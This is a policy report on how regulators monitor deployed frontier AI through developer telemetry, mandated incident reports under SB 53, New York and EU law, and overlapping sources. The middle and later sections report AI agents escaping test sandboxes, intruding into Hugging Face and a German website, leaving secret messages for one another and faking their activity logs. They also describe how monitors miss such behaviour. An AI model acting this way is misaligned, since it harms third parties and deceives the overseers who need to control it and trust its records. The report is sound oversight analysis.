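# Redundancy among the sources regulators use to monitor deployed frontier AI

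## What a regulator needs to see and what redundancy means

Governments that oversee advanced AI systems learn about them through several channels. The developer keeps telemetry, which consists of records of its systems in operation, such as logs, classifier flags and account data. Some laws require the developer to send an authority a mandated incident report when a defined kind of event occurs. Outside parties may have external audit access, a right to examine the developer's non-public systems, records and staff. Victims, users, employees and journalists also come forward on their own. This report calls each channel a monitoring source, and the party able to withhold, delay or alter what it delivers the source holder.

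These channels overlap. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's network. The company tells the regulator on Monday, and the agent's developer files its own notice on Thursday. The second report leaves the incident count at one, but the two reports will rarely contain the same facts, and the regulator could not have known beforehand which would arrive, or whether either would. The value of the second source depends on what it would have provided if the first had failed, and on what it adds when both reports arrive.

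### Systems, deployment and incidents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can perform many kinds of task. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for general-purpose systems as a whole. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, in the text that CounselStack reproduces. For monitoring, the exact definition matters less than who runs the system and for whom.

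Deployment means putting a system into operational use, whether by customers or by the developer's own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call deployment internal when a system does real work but only inside the organisation that built it. SB 53 defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and excludes doing so mainly for development or evaluation. However, the law also requires developers' safety frameworks to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*.

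The number of sources available to a regulator depends on whether a system is released or internal. A released system produces evidence that its developer does not control. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and competitors' scrutiny. They argue that an internal system generates no such signals, although it often runs with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as executing code on company servers or launching training runs. A regulator with four or five sources on a public chatbot may have to rely on the developer alone for information about a research agent built from the same model.

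"Incident" has no settled definition. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that most policy definitions, such as the OECD's, require actual harm, while others include near misses, as does the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Statutes define still narrower categories, which trigger legal duties. The wider definition suits monitoring better. It covers any event in which an AI system's behaviour, use or malfunction caused harm or nearly did. Mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

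The definition of an incident affects every figure about how well a source works. Coverage is the share of relevant incidents that a source or set of sources brings to the regulator, so the definition determines the denominator. Victims' complaints could cover most realised harms but almost no near misses, since a near miss often leaves nobody with a reason to complain. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many, and two sources that count differently may appear to overlap less than they do.

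### What evidence from training and evaluation is worth

Several incidents in 2026 happened during tests and did not involve a customer using a released product. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's notice of a security incident "during model evaluation" that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also cites an NPR story about a Meta system that breached an outside firm during security testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites Anthropic's 30 July post about three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

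Such cases are still relevant to monitoring deployed systems. They reached outsiders, so it matters who noticed and who told whom, much as it would for a released product. The fault may also lie in the model or in the controls around it, and either kind of fault may remain when the model is deployed. These cases also qualify the claim that systems kept inside a company produce no outside signals, because once an agent enters another firm's network, that firm may have its own logs.

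Rates measured in testing do not carry over to deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real use. In one experiment it cites, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise that a task is a test and behave differently. Detection conditions differ too, because a test usually has dense logs and staff whose job is to read them, but no ordinary users to complain. A developer that noticed nine out of ten escapes in its own sandbox would therefore have shown little about how much misuse it notices among millions of customers.

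### What a regulator must learn

To act on deployed systems, a regulator has to find out at least the following:

- Usage: who runs the system, in which sectors, at what volume, and with which tools and permissions.
- Misuse: who tries to do harm with it, by what means, and how often they succeed.
- Harmful model behaviour: what the system does that neither its user nor its developer wanted.
- Failed safeguards: which filter, permission or sandbox should have stopped an event and did not.
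- Harm in the world: who suffered, how badly, and through what chain of causes.
- The truth of the developer's account of all this.

No single source covers the whole list. Usage is the easiest item to monitor because the records already exist. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI at the point of use, found that all four vendors it examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex AI) track the volume of use in production. They can measure that volume by counting tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but token counts don't show the consequences of use. Harm is the hardest item to monitor because much of it happens where the developer has no monitoring. Automatic detection has gaps even inside a provider's own infrastructure. In a study of generative-AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported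 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest.

Unlike the other items, the truth of the developer's account cannot be established by collecting more of the developer's own records. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) base their recommendations on the motto "trust but verify". They treat disclosure as the foundation of accountability, but as often insufficient without independent checks. This is partly because companies have interests to protect, and partly because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks and harms of a technology spreading this fast, so even an honest account may be wrong.

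*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) made an early proposal for sorting the information into three categories. An earlier version, *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), phrased these as questions about who uses AI, how they use it, and which harms it causes.

Model integration and usage information covers which applications and industries use which models. One example is the volume of queries by industry code. The host, the company whose servers run the model, usually holds this information. Application usage information covers what people do with a product, such as the purpose of a request or how much the system uses tools like a web browser, and the application's provider usually holds it. Impact and incident information covers adverse events, near misses and wider social effects, which observers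 outside the companies usually capture better. Stein and colleagues want governments to link the three types so that an incident can be traced to the use that caused it and then to a remedy.

The scheme follows the supply chain, so its practical value depends on how many companies that chain contains. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is developer, host and application provider at once, so two of the three categories come from one source holder. In internal deployment, the users are inside the company as well. Models with openly available weights create the opposite problem, because anyone with the hardware can be a host and there may be no large company to ask. The categories also include no place for checking the developer's account, although the paper's own table shows the need. Its suggested data points include misuse statistics, such as declined requests and closed accounts, and the table notes that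 having to report them may give companies a reason to detect less misuse. A regulator that sees only a fall in account closures cannot tell whether abuse has fallen or the company is looking for it less.

### Detecting, corroborating, explaining and acting

A regulator detects an incident when it learns that something happened, corroborates it by showing that the report is true, explains it by identifying the causes, and acts on it by changing something as a result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between ongoing oversight, which checks whether a system is behaving within approved bounds, and retrospective investigation, in which investigators respond to an alleged harm by trying to determine what the system was and what had changed. Sidhu and colleagues likewise separate detecting an incident from preserving the technical and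 organisational context needed to trace its cause later.

In the example of the network intrusion, the regulator first learns of the incident from the victim's report on Monday. The victim knows what the intruder touched but may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. The developer's notice on Thursday can establish that, if its times and addresses match the victim's. The developer's logs can then show what instructions the agent had, which permissions it held and which safeguard failed. If the developer maintains that the agent reached only one machine, the regulator can check that claim against the victim's logs. A count of incidents would show total overlap between the two sources, even though each supplies facts that the other lacks. A source's unique contribution is what the regulator would no longer learn if it lost that source and kept the others, so it has to include facts about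 incidents as well as the incidents themselves.

Regulators also need timely information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that European authorities may receive information that is accurate when reported but misses the most consequential effects of AI agents, and argues for ongoing visibility over one-off reports. An early warning with little detail and a detailed report that arrives late can both be useful, but neither achieves much if nobody can act on it. Stein and colleagues point to medicine, where incident reporting works best when hospitals link it to standardised corrective actions.

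### Redundancy, duplication and complementary sources

Suppose 100 incidents occur in a year, and a regulator learns of 60 of them from one source and 50 from another. The total it learns of is 60 plus 50 minus the number that came from both sources. The two counts do not determine this overlap, so they do not determine the total.

Suppose one source catches 60 of 100 incidents and a second catches 50. If the sources are independent, the second catches half of the 40 that the first missed, so together they catch 80. If the second catches only incidents that the first also catches, the total stays at 60. If they overlap as little as possible, they share 10 incidents, because 60 and 50 add up to 10 more than 100, and together they catch all 100.

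| Relation between the two sources | Both catch | At least one catches | Regulator still learns of, if the 60% source fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share as little as possible | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| They are independent | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| The second catches part of what the first catches, by its own means | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| The second copies from the first's records | 50 | 60 | 0 |

The two bottom rows have the same overlap and the same coverage, and no comparison of incident lists in a normal year would tell them apart. They come apart when the first source fails. Where the second source works by its own means, 50 of the 60 incidents still arrive. This is redundancy, overlap that lets one source stand in for another. Where the second copies, nothing arrives. This is duplication, overlap that adds cost but no protection because both sources depend on the same record or the same source holder.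 A mandated report that a developer compiles entirely from its own logs adds little protection against a gap in those logs, however useful it may be as a legal commitment. Engineers make the same demand of safeguards under the name defence-in-depth, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as multiple layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain when one fails. (A single fault or decision that silences several sources at once is a common-cause failure.)

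Complementary sources, which catch mostly different incidents, leave a regulator vulnerable to losing one of them. In the top row the regulator learns of all 100 incidents, but 90 of them reach it through only one source, and losing the first source hides 50. The same loss hides 30 of the 80 known incidents when the sources are independent, and 10 of the 60 in the third row. With the two catch rates fixed, coverage and overlap always add up to 110, so each additional incident covered means one fewer caught by both sources. A regulator therefore has to decide whether it lacks coverage or backup more.

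### What a second source costs

One reason to add another source is that a single source would miss some incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers may impose useless or harmful measures if they act on thin evidence, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Additional sources can help them get conclusive evidence sooner.

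In every row of the table the regulator receives 110 reports, whether they describe 100 incidents or 60, and its staff must read them all and work out which ones concern the same event. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits likely far exceed that cost, but they recommend consolidating reports because fragmented schemes tire out the people who must file them. The developer's own reviewers are also burdened, because sensitive detectors raise more alerts than people can easily check.

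The most detailed data raises the greatest privacy concerns. Bommasani and colleagues consider privacy no obstacle to the great majority of the disclosures they propose, but they make an exception for detailed usage data, which is much of what an investigation of misuse needs. Asking users for consent protects them, but it skews the sample, as Stein and colleagues note, because people who know that others will read their conversations are not typical users. Removing names only partly protects users, since attackers can sometimes recover identities from pseudonymised records. Each additional holder of the data is also another target for theft, and details of successful misuse can help future attackers.

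These burdens differ across sources. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, and running it mainly takes staff time. A second copy of a developer's chat logs exposes users to further risk, and it would not include an incident that the developer never logged.

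## What developers' own usage records show

Telemetry is the most detailed source a regulator can draw on, but one company usually controls all of it. The developer decides what to log, which logs to search, which alerts staff should review and what to tell outsiders, and each decision leaves out some information.

Suppose an employee of a small software firm asks a coding agent to repair a failing backup job. The agent can run commands and browse the web. It works for forty minutes, finds a password in an old file and uses it to open online storage that belongs to a different company.

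### From the session to the regulator

To work on the backup server, the model writes a command, and software on the firm's side runs it and sends the result back in a new request. Forty minutes of work might therefore reach the developer as 200 separate requests. According to *Beyond Training*, providers record how many input and output tokens each request involved, how many tokens the model used for reasoning, which account sent the request and, at most providers, which region handled it. Abuse-monitoring logs can hold more. OpenAI's developer documentation describes logs that may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that sort text by the kind of risk it carries.

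The developer's records leave out a good deal. The account belongs to the software firm or a reseller and may not identify the employee. The developer sees the command the model wrote, but learns what the command did only if the firm's software returns the result. If several agents had shared the work, their memory systems might not have kept enough for an investigator to trace which agent did what, a weakness Sidhu and colleagues point out.

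Fast classifiers then check the session's inputs and outputs while it runs, slower and costlier ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of aggregated logs look for failures that both missed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that nobody authorised, in all external use where the model operates tools. The backup session could still pass, because reading a file and connecting to a server are ordinary steps, and only their sequence and someone else's ownership of the storage make them an intrusion. If the fast classifier misses it, the slower one may never examine it. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning might catch an intention that the commands do not reveal, although OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its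 predecessor's.

If a classifier flags the session, a person may have to judge the alert. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* terms, from September 2025, allowed authorised employees to assess flagged prompts and ask the customer for clarification. A reviewer of the backup session could read the text but would have no record of who owns the storage, and the customer might not know either. If the reviewer takes the session for routine maintenance, the log will record a dismissed alert rather than an incident.

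A confirmed alert goes to whoever handles incidents, if the company has such a team, but the company can still do nothing about the cause. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of eleven developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for incident response and investigation. Six explicitly described monitoring outputs, and the other five were vague about it. Internal practice may be better or worse than these public commitments. The industry also has no standard severity scale, so one developer could treat the session as an emergency and another as a terms-of-service violation.

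Finally, the developer has to send information outside the company. The law sometimes requires this. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* notes that the company must report apparent child sexual abuse material. Where no such duty applies, the developer may close the account and write to the customer without telling any authority. The session may then reach the regulator only as one closed account in a published total.

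### Ten million sessions and one hundred incidents

Suppose a developer runs 10 million sessions in a month and 100 of them are incidents. Its classifier detects 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions. That produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so a reviewer who opens an alert at random has about a 0.9% chance of finding an incident.

Even at this low false-alarm rate, false alarms far outnumber incidents, which occur in one session in 100,000. For half of the alerts to be real, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about one in 111,000 harmless sessions. At ten minutes per alert, the month's alerts take about 1,680 hours to review, or the full-time work of ten or eleven people. A second filter that kept 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones would leave reviewers with 281 alerts, of which 81 were real. But the developer would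 miss 19 incidents instead of 10.

A regulator that asked for all the raw data would face the same problem with fewer staff and less knowledge of the product. It would hold 10 million private sessions to find the 100 that contain incidents, and it would need its own classifier. Asking only for the alerts would cut the volume about a thousandfold, but some 99% of the files would still concern harmless sessions, and none would contain the ten incidents that the developer's classifier missed. Random checks would be very unlikely to find any of those ten, because a sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions would contain an average of 0.01 incidents.

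The regulator would learn more by testing detection directly. If it staged 200 sessions of misuse through ordinary accounts and the developer flagged 180, it could estimate the detection rate at 90%, plus or minus about four points, for the kinds of misuse it had staged. It could also re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts to see how often reviewers had dismissed a real incident. Raw records are most useful once the regulator already knows of a case, for instance from a victim, because it then needs only the 200 requests of one session and knows roughly when they occurred.

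### Forms in which telemetry can reach a regulator

A regulator can receive telemetry in at least five forms. The delays below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Form | Detail | Delay | Privacy cost | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published aggregates | Totals and a few chosen cases | Months | Low | Comparison with outside evidence |
| Periodic statistics | A fixed set of counts | Up to a full reporting period | Low, unless groups are small | Fixed definitions, comparison over time and between companies |
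| Answers to requests | As deep as the question | Days to weeks | High if the answer includes conversations | Follow-up questions, victims' records |
| Queries run on the developer's premises | Counts or matches drawn from full records | Hours to days, once the system exists | Low to moderate | The regulator writes the query, but must still test whether the log is complete |
| Continuous feed | Individual events | Minutes | Highest | Visible gaps in the feed, staged test events |

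Periodic statistics are the easiest to make routine. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives regular aggregated data from payment companies and can use a 2017 law to compel businesses to answer surveys. They warn that voluntary schemes depend on goodwill, so the companies on the best terms with government may supply the most. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit a quarterly summary concerning their internal use of their models. However, Kwon and Casper observe that the state receives summaries of risk without the underlying evaluation data, and that the law provides no independent way to verify them.

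Requests can yield much more detailed information, but only if the regulator knows what to ask for and whom to ask. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Kwon and Casper note that officials would first have to know which companies to investigate, and that they would have little reason to look into a system that a company uses only internally.

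A regulator can run queries on a developer's records at the developer's premises and take away only the answers, instead of collecting the records as usual. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) discusses a cryptographic version, multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly calculate a statistic without revealing their raw records. The paper concerns checks for discrimination, but the method would also suit checks for intrusions. A regulator with a list of network addresses reported by victims and a developer with its own logs could count the matches without showing each other their data.

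The weakness is that the calculation depends on the records the developer supplies. *Beyond Training* estimates that a related safeguard, in which sealed hardware certifies what code it ran, is two to three years from routine use. Such a certificate could show that the approved query ran correctly, but not that the developer had supplied every record. *Beyond Training* also found that none of the twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms in its taxonomy was adequate against a state-level operator determined to defeat it.

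Kwon and Casper compare a continuous feed to the access of US nuclear inspectors, who work on site and see monitoring data in real time. The comparison is fair on speed but weaker on content, because reactor readings contain no private information, such as medical questions, and engineers know in advance which readings signal danger. In the example above, an unfiltered feed of AI sessions would bring the regulator 10,000 false alerts a month. If the developer filtered the feed first, the regulator would again depend on the developer's judgement.

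All five forms of telemetry draw on the same records, and so does any auditor who relies on the developer's log. Adding more forms can therefore improve detail, speed or the chance of catching an inconsistency, but it adds no protection against a gap in the log.

### What developers publish

Usage studies count what large numbers of customers do. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort a sample of messages without people reading them. They reported that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. The study covered only consumer accounts, which excluded business customers and the programming interface through which the backup agent would probably run. For *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025)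 at Anthropic analysed more than four million Claude conversations and found that software development and writing accounted for nearly half of use.

The Anthropic study relied on a system in which a model summarises conversations, groups similar summaries and reports only groups above a minimum size. The minimum protects individuals, but it also removes rare events. At the rate in the worked example, four million sessions would contain about 40 incidents. If those incidents differed from one another, few or none would form a group large enough to report. A regulator can therefore get good information on usage from such studies, but very little on incidents.

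Threat reports describe a few cases of misuse in detail, including methods and targets. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. In November 2025 Anthropic described a state-sponsored group that had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic had detected the activity about two months earlier, in mid-September. Neither company could say how many similar operations it had missed, so the share they detected cannot be calculated from these figures.

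In a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from internal rather than public use, OpenAI's monitoring flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and its other alignment tests also suggest an improvement. But as with account closures, a lower count could mean weaker detection, so a regulator would need the monitor's detection rate for each model before concluding that misconduct had fallen by half.

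### Where the records run out

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless the law or a need to prevent harm requires longer. *Beyond Training* reports that Google's cloud keeps logs for 90 days as standard and 60 days for certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, but Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* terms set a maximum of 30 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the backup case, if the storage owner discovered the intrusion after six weeks and the regulator wrote to the developer that day, the session would still be in the logs if they were kept for 60 days, but not if they were kept for 30. A regulator that hears from a victim should therefore ask the developer to preserve its logs before sending detailed questions.

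OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from abuse-monitoring logs, which the industry calls zero data retention. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own zero-retention option for its most capable models and required at least 30 days' retention, even for customers who used the models through other companies' clouds. Large customers objected, and the requirement lasted less than three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic replaced it with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes as giving customers the same privacy as zero retention.

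OpenAI planned to begin rolling out a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in September 2026. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, the system looks for patterns across related interactions and returns limited safety signals. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls or under encryption keys the customer holds. The system could catch the backup agent's sequence of innocent-looking steps, which a check of each prompt alone would miss.

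Under zero-retention terms, an investigator who wanted to know what an agent had done would have to ask the customer. An honest customer would give the regulator a source other than the developer, but if the customer is misusing the model, the suspect holds the evidence. Exceptions are technically possible, since OpenAI already retains images flagged as possible child abuse material under its zero-retention terms. A legislator could in principle require the same for other serious alerts, though false alarms would mean storing some innocent customers' content.

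When customers use a developer's models through a cloud partner, the partner or the customer may also hold usage records. *Beyond Training* notes that when a customer uses Anthropic's models through Google, Google can write the requests and responses to a database that the customer owns. This works only if the customer has chosen a regional connection rather than the global one. Google's abuse monitoring keeps separate records under its own rules. The 2025 terms exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts, which larger businesses typically use, from prompt logging. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* now overrides customers' earlier choices about prompt storage for the models it covers. A regulator that wrote only to Anthropic could miss records held by Google or the customer, and it would have to read three sets of terms to learn which records should exist.

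The developer of an open-weight model may have no usage records. Stein and colleagues point out that a cloud company hosting such a model still processes its usage data, so a regulator can ask that company for information, but it has no equivalent source when people run copies on their own machines. Users can also fine-tune a copy (train it further) to remove its safeguards. Someone banned by a commercial provider has an obvious reason to switch to an open-weight model. A fall in the misuse that large developers report may therefore mean that some misuse has moved to places where nobody logs it.

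Even a perfect log doesn't record what happens after an output leaves the system. A developer may have the text of a fraudulent email or a faulty program but no record of who lost money to the email or which hospital the program failed in. Application companies are closer to these effects, but often not close enough to see them. Of the eleven developers whose frameworks Sidhu and colleagues compared, only Microsoft and NVIDIA described ways to follow systems or outputs downstream. Microsoft offers its customers monitoring tools, and NVIDIA describes watermarks that let others identify AI-made content. In the backup case, the developer's log might end with the agent's message that the backup works again, and the other company's losses would appear, if anywhere, in that company's own records.

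## Incident reports required by law

Without a reporting law, the company in the backup case could close the agent's account and tell no authority. Where a law makes such an event reportable, failing to report it is a violation that can lead to a fine. But the developer still has to notice the event and judge whether it meets the legal definition.

### From the event to the authority

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

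- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

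A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

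A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If nobody at the company notices the incident, the 15-day period never begins, so a dismissed alert or an unlogged session leaves a gap in both the reports and the telemetry. Outsiders sometimes notice first. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

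The developer's staff decide whether an event meets the definition. If they decide it doesn't, the reporting section of SB 53 requires nothing further from them. An authority that receives no reports can't tell whether there were no incidents, whether developers judged many close cases to be below the threshold, or whether they ignored the law. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local.

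The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend it later but does not have to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what such a report can leave out: how the developer detected the breach, how long it took to respond, whether similar events had happened before, and how hard the sandbox was to escape. When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. That authority can be a police force, so the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the ordinary reports, may not be the first to be told.

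Finally, the office has to decide which reports deserve attention, and a four-item form gives officials little basis for ranking them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the triage of incident information among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year, including near misses. Developers discover 600 of them, and 20 of those meet the legal definition. The developers recognise 16 of the 20 and file reports on 15, all of which the authority follows up. The authority therefore covers 1.5% of incidents. The legal threshold removes 580 incidents, more than all the other stages together. If developers discovered 900 incidents instead of 600, the authority would still receive only 22 or 23 reports. The 15 reports may describe the worst events of the year, so they could account for much more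 than 1.5% of the harm.

### What the laws require

The table compares the reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union. The EU has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Developers of these general-purpose models can sign and follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties.

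| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What the public or legislature sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, an appropriate authority | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
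| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, not yet in full effect | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authorities | No general duty to publish reports | Set by member states |
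| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents as above; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

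Illinois' SB 315 belongs with the first two rows because it also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena found that all three states define the term identically. Developers have only one definition to learn, but an incident that falls outside it in California also falls outside it in New York and Illinois. The three laws therefore back each other up only when a developer neglects to file in one of the states.

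The penalties in California and the EU give developers different incentives to take a doubtful case seriously. California's maximum of $1 million applies to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a company just above that threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models would be about fifteen times as much for the same company.

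Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 and the US FRONTIER Act are proposals, so neither requires anyone to report incidents yet. California's plans to widen SB 53 are also proposals.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. Being internal does not by itself exempt the event from SB 53, since the state's report form includes a question about internal use. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

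Most of the definition clearly does not apply. The agents evaded their developer's control and attacked another company's computers without human direction, which is the kind of conduct the law associates with catastrophic risk. But nobody reported a death or injury, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. Loss of control, however complete, does not count without physical harm. Under the same wording, the theft of a frontier model's weights would not trigger a report either if nobody was hurt.

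Only the clause on deception covers an event before it does harm. SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking within a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive the company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply.

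In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because no public account established whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsified logs are strong evidence of deception aimed at a developer's monitoring. The remaining question is whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy because the actual damage was so far from mass casualties.

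Snow testified more than two weeks before METR's findings appeared, so his answer cannot have taken them into account. If the findings changed the legal position, OpenAI's 15 days would have begun when it discovered those facts, and OpenAI would again have made that judgment itself. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer or regulator often needs an investigation to establish deception or increased risk, but under SB 53 the developer must establish them before it owes a report that might prompt an investigation.

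The narrow wording was partly a political choice. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill emerged weaker after the technology industry lobbied. The EU's Code of Practice shows that a different threshold can at least be drafted. Its category for serious cybersecurity breaches does not require anyone to be hurt, so an intrusion like this one would be more likely to qualify under the EU code than under California's law.

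### What wider definitions would add

A law requiring a report whenever a model enters an outsider's computer system without permission would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, the breaches that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards, and a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. The May incident became public only when Reuters reported it. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents. The governor's office cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (release in Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). A state office could easily read a few dozen reports a year.

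The number could be much larger for released products. A careful company would also report its doubts in cases like the backup agent's, where it cannot tell who owns the storage.

Near misses would add far more reports. In the earlier example, the classifier correctly flagged 90 incidents in a developer's 10 million monthly sessions. If the law made each of these reportable, the developer would file over 1,000 reports a year. If the developer forwarded its alerts without reviewing them, it would file about 120,000 a year.

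The effect of a wider definition on the authority depends on how it chooses which reports to follow up. Suppose the definition covers 200 of the 600 incidents developers discover, and developers report 150 of them. Cautious companies also report 300 events that turn out to be nothing. The authority then has 450 reports, including the 15 severe ones it would have received anyway, and its staff can follow up 90. If they choose at random, they will reach about 30 real incidents instead of 15, but only three of the severe ones. If each report has a reliable severity grade, they can follow up all 15 severe cases first and still have time for 75 others. Sidhu and colleagues found that the industry has no shared severity scale, so a legislature that widens the definition would need to supply one. If a victim comes forward, officials can still search the reports that nobody followed up.

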